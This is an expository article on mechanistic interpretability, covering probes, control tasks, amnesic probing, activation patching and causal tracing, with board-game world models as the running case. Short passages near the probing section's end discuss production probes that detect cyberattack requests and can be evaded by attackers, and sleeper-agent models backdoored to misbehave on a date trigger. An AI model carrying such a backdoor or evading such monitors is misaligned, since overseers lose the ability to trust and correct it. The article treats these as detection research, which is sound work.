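# Mechanistic interpretability of language models: probes, circuits and causal tests of learned world models

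## What does it mean to find a world model inside a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how the network turns them into an output. Many of the networks studied are language models, whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers have put a good deal of effort into finding out whether a model that processes a description of a room, or the moves of a game, forms an internal record of the room or the board, or only tracks which words tend to follow which. They call such a record a world model. The term is hard to define precisely, and experiments on world models support claims of quite different strength.

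Much of the work now called mechanistic interpretability predates the name. From about 2016, researchers in natural language processing trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical properties off a network's internal numbers. Separately, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI traced how neurons in image classifiers combine into larger mechanisms, or circuits. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which only highlight the pixels that mattered to a decision. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, mostly without engaging with the researchers already studying them. Some complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods, but much of the older community later adopted the new name, for reasons that included funding and students. Saphra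 and Wiegreffe identify four meanings now in use. The strictest requires a causal explanation that runs through the network's internal representations, and the loosest covers all interpretability research on AI.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a model of a board game, moves. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that did come next more probable, without giving the model any separate information about what the tokens refer to.

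Most current language models are transformers. One run of a transformer from input to prediction, a forward pass, begins by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, typically some hundreds or thousands of numbers long. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then adds to the stream twice. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and we leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, then

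$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The first addition comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", transforms the result and adds it to the stream.

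The second addition comes from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative values with zero), and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

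Attention heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and every component's contribution. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where what one layer writes persists until another layer deletes it. This linear structure makes a transformer unusually easy to separate into components. It also means that rotating the whole stream, and rotating the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same, so there is no reason to expect the 17th number in the stream to mean anything by itself.

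### Features and the logit lens

If single numbers need not mean anything, interpreting a network requires some other unit. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the network's parameters as the program and its activations as the memory. An engineer can't understand an instruction that adds 5 to a memory location without knowing what that location holds, and so must first divide the memory into variables. Features are the network's counterpart of variables. Olah concedes that they are hard to define. A definition limited to properties people can name excludes any that have no name, while one that admits any function of the input includes arbitrary mixtures such as "car and cat".

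Much of the research gets by on a working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: a feature corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space. The projection $\phi^\top h$ then measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activations should push the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version every feature works this way, so that $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, with a strength $\alpha_i$ for each feature. The weak version makes the claim only for some. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, find good support for the weak version in the success of linear probes and of steering along single directions. They also list enough nonlinear counterexamples that they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation and not a law. (Nor do the directions have to be at right angles.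 Networks may hold more features than they have dimensions, an idea called superposition.)

The logit lens is the simplest tool that relies on this geometry. It takes the output matrix $W_U$, which is meant for the final layer, and computes $W_U h_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that processes the sequence A B C A B. The lens might show C entering the twenty most likely tokens at layer 6 and becoming the most likely by the final layer.

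The logit lens works only if the middle layers represent information in a format that the output matrix can decode, and often they don't. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their tuned lens first passes each layer's vector through a learned correction, $W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, fitted so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final one. Because it is fitted to the final prediction, the tuned lens tends to miss the intermediate steps.

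Both lenses produce only token predictions, which is an important limit when looking for world models. If a model's vocabulary consists of game moves, a lens can show a move becoming more likely from layer to layer, but showing that a particular square holds a black disc requires training a probe.

### The dispute, and two meanings of "world model"

The world-model experiments grew out of an argument about how much next-token prediction can teach. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether a network memorises "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between tokens, or represents the process that produces the tokens. This matters in practice because correlations that hold in the training data can fail elsewhere. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, found that the two sides still largely fail to engage with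 each other's arguments. Sceptics call language models "stochastic parrots" and cite their failures on easy tasks, while the other side cites their success on hard tasks that they were never explicitly trained to do.

Part of the difficulty is terminology. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting, a world model is a simulator that predicts how the environment will change and how that change depends on the agent's actions. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a large network to do this for game-like environments, then trained a small controller on top of it. The designers had built the world model into that system, so nobody had to look for it.

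Interpretability researchers usually use "world model" in a weaker sense, for something harder to locate. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever process generates the data. The representation doesn't have to predict the results of actions or be useful for planning.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make this precise. Let $W$ be the world, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into input data, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns the data into activations $Z$. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two functions, $\varphi: W \to M$ and $g: Z \to M$, such that

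$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

In words, describing the world directly with $\varphi$ gives the same answer as using $g$ to read the description off the activations. Both functions have to be simple. Otherwise any $g$ would satisfy the definition, since one could define $\varphi$ as whatever $g$ outputs. In practice $g$ is usually a linear probe.

They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if an equally simple function could not have read it straight from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding geography inside a language model is weaker evidence of a learned world model than it may seem. A world model is *emergent* only if it could not be read just as simply from the output, and *causal* if it determines some aspect of what the network does. Their example is a network trained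 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was positive. When researchers fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and when they fixed it at another, the network wrote unfavourable text. The neuron did not determine which character came next, so it was a causal but very incomplete world model.

The definition concerns how a system works internally, not how well it performs. A program that looks up every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves in a table could predict the board perfectly, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not call that a model of the game. A network can also represent the state of its world and still rely on crude shortcuts for much of its output.

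### Four claims about a lamp

A simple made-up example shows how much the possible claims differ. A lamp is initially off. A model reads twenty tokens, each either "toggle" or "wait", and then predicts whether the lamp is "on" or "off". The lamp is on exactly when the number of toggles is odd. There are $2^{20}$ possible histories, a little over a million, but only two lamp states.

**The state is decodable.** A linear probe reads the lamp's state from the activations at the last token. No weighted sum of the raw tokens separates odd from even, so the network has done some of the computation, though probe controls are needed to tell how much of that is due to training. In this toy example the representation is not emergent, because the lamp's state is the answer and something near the output has to carry it. A more serious problem is that the residual stream can contain information the network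 doesn't use. For example, the state might lie along one direction while the output matrix reads another.

**The model uses it.** Let $u$ be a unit vector for which $u^\top h$ is $+1$ when the lamp is on and $-1$ when it is off. Suppose we replace $h$ with $h - 2u$ after three toggles, when the model answers "on". If the answer changes to "off", it depended on that direction. If the answer stays the same, either the model doesn't use that direction or it has a second copy of the lamp's state that the edit missed.

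**The model computes it by a known mechanism.** Many networks that work differently would pass both tests. One might combine neighbouring tokens in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and finish in five layers. Another might need only one layer, with a single attention head that weights all twenty tokens equally, so that its output encodes the fraction that are toggles. Sixteen idealised neurons then respond to that fraction. Neuron 1 fires if there was at least one toggle, neuron 2 if there were at least two, and so on. Odd-numbered neurons push the stream towards "on" and even-numbered ones push it back. With three toggles, neurons 1 and 3 push towards "on" and only neuron 2 pushes back, so the answer is "on". If this account is right, silencing neuron 3 should turn the answer to "off" for every odd count from 3 to 15 and change nothing else.

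**The model treats it coherently.** A model should treat histories that leave the lamp in the same state the same way, but this network doesn't. It has no neuron for a seventeenth toggle, so with 17 or 19 toggles it answers "off" although the lamp is on. That affects 1,160 histories, about one in 900. On random histories the network is 99.9% accurate, the probe does well, the edit works and the mechanism is completely understood. But the network is wrong 46% of the time on histories in which nine tokens out of ten are toggles.

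The four claims are ordered more by ambition than by strict logic. A lookup table with a million entries would give coherent answers without containing any lamp state, so coherent outputs alone do not establish the other three claims. Someone who says "the model has a world model of the lamp" is presumably claiming all four.

### Why researchers use games

This programme is hard even to begin with ordinary text, because the true state is seldom available. For example, researchers have to ask human readers to label a reviewer's mood. Freeborn adds that people tend to confuse the question of whether a language model grasps language with the question of whether that gives it a grasp of the world.

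A board game avoids both problems. A short program computes the exact position after any list of moves, so every probe has a correct label to learn from. The same program can generate millions of legal games. If a researcher turns one disc from white to black, it can also list the legal moves on the altered board, even if that position never occurred in a game. The researcher can then make the matching change inside the network and check whether its predicted moves agree with the program's list. A model that outputs moves never has to output the contents of a square, so a board found inside it is less likely to be a by-product of the task, as the lamp's state was.

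Games with nothing hidden have a further advantage, which Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, bring out in work on poker. If $h_t$ now stands for the history of tokens so far and $z$ for the hidden state of the world, the ideal prediction is

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1} \mid z, h_t)\, p(z \mid h_t).$$

In poker the last factor spreads probability over many possible deals, but in chess or Othello the moves determine the board, so all the probability falls on one state and the probe has a single right answer. But these games are far tidier than anything a general language model faces, because their rules are fixed and there is no doubt about the state.

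In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on lists of chess moves and found that the models predicted legal moves with high accuracy, as if they tracked the board. The researchers judged this only from the predictions and did not examine how the models represented the board internally. Li, Hopkins and colleagues later studied this question using Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games to memorise.

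## What does an accurate probe show?

Of the four claims about the lamp, probes test the first, that its state is decodable. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the procedure for image classifiers, and it has changed little since:

1. Run the trained network on many inputs and record the activation vector $h$ at one layer. In a language model, also choose a token position.
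2. Label each vector with the true value of the property, for example whether a certain square is empty, black or white.
3. Fit a classifier $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which gives each possible label a probability. The fitting adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and leaves the network itself alone.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

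This is a linear probe. For a stream of 512 numbers and three possible labels, it has 1,539 parameters. An MLP probe adds one or more layers of neurons between the input and the output, as in $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ replaces negative values with zero, so it can detect properties that no weighted sum of the inputs separates.

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes for the category of the picture were wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% of the time after the last. No layer can add information about the picture, since each one receives only what the previous one passed on, but later layers arrange the information in a form that is easier for a probe to use. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion next to the same kind of data printed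 as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but a person would recognize danger only from the photograph.

Unlike a thermometer, a strong enough probe can compute the property it is meant to detect. Suppose the activations at the last token held only an unprocessed copy of the lamp's twenty tokens. A linear probe could not read the lamp's state from them, but an MLP probe with twenty hidden neurons could, by counting the toggles. Anyone who looked only at the MLP probe's accuracy would conclude that the network had computed the state, when in fact the probe had.

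### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and applied it to every occurrence. "Run" might be tagged as an adjective whether the sentence uses it as a noun or a verb. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

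In an invented example, a test text has 1,000 words, 960 of which also occur in the training text. One probe memorises a tag for each training word and guesses the most common tag for the 40 unfamiliar words, getting 4 of them right. On the control task it gets 960 + 4 words right, or 96.4%. On the real task, the memorised tags are right for 90% of the familiar words, so it gets 864 + 4 right, or 86.8%. Its selectivity is therefore 86.8 − 96.4 = −9.6 points. A second probe scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task, for a selectivity of 35 points. The second result is much harder to explain by memorisation.

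Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer were as follows.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real task and by over twenty points on the meaningless one. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did. Linear probes can also memorise a lot, as the linear probe's 71% accuracy on the meaningless task shows.

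Selectivity also ranked the layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to predict the tag.

There are reasonable objections to judging probes by selectivity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports conflicting results. Its method, which prompts the model for the tag instead of training a separate classifier,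 scored 74% on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, because activations that make words easy to identify also make the control task easy. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the property is missing.

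### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues also have a more basic objection. Let $T$ be the property, $S$ the input and $R$ the activations. The information that the activations carry about the property is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

the uncertainty about $T$ minus what remains once $R$ is known. The network computes $R$ from $S$, and processing cannot add information about the input, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If different inputs always produce different activations, which is a mild assumption, the two are equal. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about language and nothing about the network. On this view simple probes have no special merit either, because the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of the information.

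The objection is especially strong for board games. The sequence of moves determines the board position, so any network that gives each sequence its own vector contains complete information about the position, even if it is untrained.

The experiments in the same paper suggest that this account omits how easily a probe can extract information. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer whose vectors depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector everywhere. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and one on fastText reduced it to 0.39. But in six of the eleven languages, the BERT probe recovered less information than the fastText probe. A vector that identifies a word and its context cannot carry less information than the word alone, so the BERT probes must have missed information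 that was there. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define "ease" properly.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer such a definition. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. How many bits must the sender transmit? In their "online" version, the sender transmits a first block of labels without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$, the first of which holds $n_1$ labels, the total is

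$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid h_i)},$$

where $q_j(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$ gives to the correct label $y_i$. Take 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If a probe needs 100 of them before it can give each correct answer a probability of 0.9, the remaining 900 cost 0.15 bits each and the total is about 237 bits. If it needs 800, the total is about 830 bits, although both probes end up equally accurate.

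On ELMo's bottom layer, where word vectors don't depend on context, Voita and Titov's MLP probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Description length ranked the two tasks correctly, at 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. One layer up, the lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. Without a probe, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits. Across ten probe designs on the bottom layer, accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly in eight cases and description length in none.

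This seems to me the best available answer to the information-theoretic objection, but "easy" here means easy for a particular family of probes. An MLP probe with a thousand hidden neurons may quickly learn to extract information that the network's next layer can't use. A linear probe's success is stronger evidence that the next layer can use the information, because attention heads and MLP neurons also start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream.

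### Baselines

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. The crudest baseline is to always predict the majority class, the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) report a probe on BERT that labels named entities with 93.5% accuracy, but this baseline would score 86.1%.

Two further baselines separate what training contributed from what a probe could find without it. The first is to probe the raw input, or the word vectors before any layer has processed them, which checks Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for calling a world model learned. The second is to probe a network of the same design with random weights. Voita and Titov did both by keeping ELMo's word vectors and replacing every weight above them with random matrices. For part-of-speech tags, probes scored 91.3% on the word vectors, 95.7% on the random network's first layer and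 97.8% on the trained network's first layer. For labelling phrases, the figures were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%. Training those upper weights therefore added only about two points for part-of-speech tags, where accuracy was higher, and nearly nine for phrase labels.

Probes do well on random networks because even random weights mix information from neighbouring words, which gives the probe more features to use. Alain and Bengio saw the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where passing the images through untrained layers cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

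Some shortcuts need their own controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on those. All 50 real probes beat their controls on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. Probes of board-game models need similar care, because the stage of the game already predicts much about which squares are full.

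### Decodable but not needed

Even a probe that beats every baseline may have found information the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some on ordinary data and others only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. When they probed one type of network for tense, accuracy was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training, where chance was 50%.

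Much of this came from the word vectors, which already contained grammatical information from separate training. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and nearly the same for both networks. In an artificial version of the task, they inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the letter well above chance even though it had no bearing on the answer. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, presumably because they had less capacity.

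Elazar and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by removing a property and seeing whether the network got worse. In amnesic probing, one trains a linear probe, takes its direction $w$, and deletes that direction from the activations:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the procedure repeats until linear probes do no better than always guessing the most common class. Deleting directions does damage regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

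*Amnesic Probing* removed linguistic information from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Removing coarse part-of-speech information meant deleting 264 directions and cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting 264 random directions left it at 89.7%. A probe could find the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for the majority class, yet removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy.

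In those runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases begin lowered performance by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, somewhat more than random deletion did. The information was nearly useless at that layer under those conditions, but an earlier layer may have used it. Barez and colleagues add that a network may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere, so unchanged performance doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the property.

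A drop in performance is not conclusive either, because the deletion can also remove correlated properties, and it removes only what linear probes can find. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers to state the assumptions behind such tests, including that the concept occupies a small part of the activation space and that the deletion removes the concept completely.

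### Probes on unfamiliar data

Held-out data usually comes from the same source as the training data, so any correlation the probe exploited will still hold there. Data from a different source provides a stricter test. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) probed language models for the proficiency of people writing in a foreign language. Agreement with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.587 on text collections used in training and 0.379 on new ones. The probes' lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. They had apparently learned to recognise languages and topics that happened to coincide with high or low grades.

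A probe's failure on new data doesn't always mean that the information is gone. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They worked poorly on new datasets, particularly ones with long answers, but new probes trained on those datasets did well, so correctness was still decodable, though in a different way.

The problem matters in practice because companies now use probes to monitor their models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that those trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the signal from a harmful passage in a long text. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead helped with long prompts, but the probes also needed varied training data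 to handle other changes in the input, and determined attackers could still evade them. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

Other probes have transferred better. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had mixed up which details in a text belonged together. Without retraining, the probes still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested when the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests kept similar accuracy on later versions of a model, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. On an independent set of prompts, however, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Transfer between models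 therefore does not guarantee that a probe has found the intended property, because a probe for a correlated property can transfer just as well.

### What a good result licenses

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that an accurate probe shows only that information is decodable from a layer. If a probe accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request, for example, that doesn't establish that the model represents refusal in that layer or that the layer computes it.

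For a board game, a careful claim would be that, on games like those in the test set, a linear probe can predict the contents of the squares much better from a given layer's activations than from the moves or from an untrained network. That is evidence that training produced an accessible encoding of the board, which is a stronger conclusion than that the information is present, something that was never in doubt. The probe also gives researchers specific directions in the activations to experiment on.

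Poor accuracy is harder to interpret. Ravichander and colleagues think a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, since a network can hardly rely on what it doesn't encode. But Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a failed probe that a property is absent, because the network may encode it in a form the probe cannot read.

Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring, because a monitor can work without anyone knowing whether the model uses the signal it detects. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a date in 2024. Researchers took the difference between a model's average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%.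 But to claim that a model's moves depend on its internal representation of the board, a researcher has to change that representation and see whether the moves change too.

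## How can one test whether the model uses the information?

To test whether a network uses the information a probe has read, researchers change some activations partway through a forward pass, let the remaining layers run as usual and see how the output differs. In the lamp example, this meant replacing $h$ with $h - 2u$. Interventions differ in how much of the network they change and what they replace the original activations with, and both choices affect what a result means.

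### Ablation

The crudest intervention removes a component, such as an attention head, and measures how much worse the model does. Later layers still need some vector in place of the component's output, and there are three usual substitutes:

- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another input.

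Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning in a network. If a head adds roughly the same large vector to the residual stream on every input, later layers may rely on that constant, and zero ablation removes it along with the head's input-specific contribution. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation, but the average of a "Paris" vector and a "Rome" vector may not correspond to any city. Resample ablation avoids this problem by inserting an output the component produced on another input.

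Zero and mean ablation also don't show which information a head contributes. To complete "The Colosseum is in", a model has to represent that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a head that contributes to any of these may make the answer wrong.

### Activation patching

Activation patching isolates one of these factors by comparing two prompts that differ only in it. For example, the clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in".

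1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

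$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

In an invented example, the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one. Patching head X raises it from −3.0 to 2.6, so $R = 5.6/7 = 0.8$. Repeating this for every head, layer and token position maps where the information about the landmark matters.

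This direction of patching, from clean to corrupted, is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Noising goes the other way. It inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the original activation was *necessary*. Its effect is the share of the seven-point gap that the model loses. The two tests can disagree completely:

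| Head | LD after denoising | Share restored | LD after noising | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.6 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Y | −2.3 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 0.8 |

Restoring head X alone recovers most of the answer, but removing it has little effect, presumably because another head supplies the same information. Removing head Y damages the answer, but restoring it alone does little because it also depends on another component that is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to OR and AND gates. Someone who ran only one of the two tests would overlook one of the heads.

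Denoising a late component can also restore the answer without revealing the earlier steps. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron is enough to restore "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. Noising can identify both components, because disrupting either one prevents the circuit from producing "Prize".

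Every patching result depends on the pair of prompts used. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that establish that the answer should be a country, because both prompts activate those components equally.

### Paths, directions and subspaces

Patching a head normally affects everything downstream of it. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen component and keeps the other inputs as they were. Suppose head A affects the output, and so does a later head B that reads from A. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B merely amplifies the signal. Ordinary patching can give the same result in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them because changing the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

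Steering changes part of a vector by adding a multiple of a chosen direction, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ might come from a probe or from the difference between average activations in two conditions. It needs no second prompt, but the researcher has to choose the strength $\alpha$, and a probe's direction often works poorly for steering. Even when steering works, it supports only a limited conclusion. If adding a vector makes a model refuse requests, Joshi and colleagues would accept that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreak.

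Subspace patching takes the size of the change from a second prompt. For a unit vector $v$, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

The projection on $v$ now has its value from prompt A, and everything orthogonal to $v$ keeps its value from prompt B. This seems ideal for testing a feature that a probe has found, although it can also mislead, as described below.

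### Causal tracing and the editing dispute

These methods come from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of one variable's effect on another passes through an intermediate variable. As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, activation patching treats an activation as the intermediate variable and sets it to the value it would have had under a different input. Vig and colleagues used this approach to study gender bias in language models in 2020.

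In 2022 Meng and colleagues used a variant, causal tracing, to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restored clean activations a few layers at a time. Restoring early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token had the largest effects. They also introduced ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to an MLP's output matrix. After a successful edit, the model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

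Successfully editing a fact in one layer does not show that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit, and that ROME also worked in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored. Evidently an edit can change an answer without changing the part of the model that normally produces it.

### Activations the model never produces

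Later layers learn to process only the kinds of vector that earlier layers produce. Zeros, averages, random noise and large steering vectors may all be unlike those vectors, in which case the experiment measures how the network reacts to unfamiliar input.

Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to" with "Mary". Certain heads, called Name Movers, attend to the correct name and copy it. On clean prompts, they gave that name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads switched to it. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that normally guide the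 Name Movers recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference after noise was added, compared with 1.04 after the name was replaced.

The choice also affected the evidence on factual recall. The peak in GPT-2 XL's middle MLP layers was two to five times higher when Zhang and Nanda added noise to the subject than when they replaced it with a similar one. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak. They don't conclude that the noise results are wrong, but they recommend replacing words with similar ones wherever possible. A similar precaution for steering is to keep the projection on $v$ within its range on ordinary inputs.

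### Components that compensate

Ablating an important head may do surprisingly little damage, because later components change their output in response. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. For example, GPT-2 small has backup Name Mover heads that start copying the name when the main ones are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate by McGrath and colleagues that such compensation restores about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6.

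To account for backups, researchers can freeze later components at their original outputs and measure the head's direct effect, or ablate the head and its suspected backups together. Denoising can also show that a head is sufficient even when a backup makes it unnecessary.

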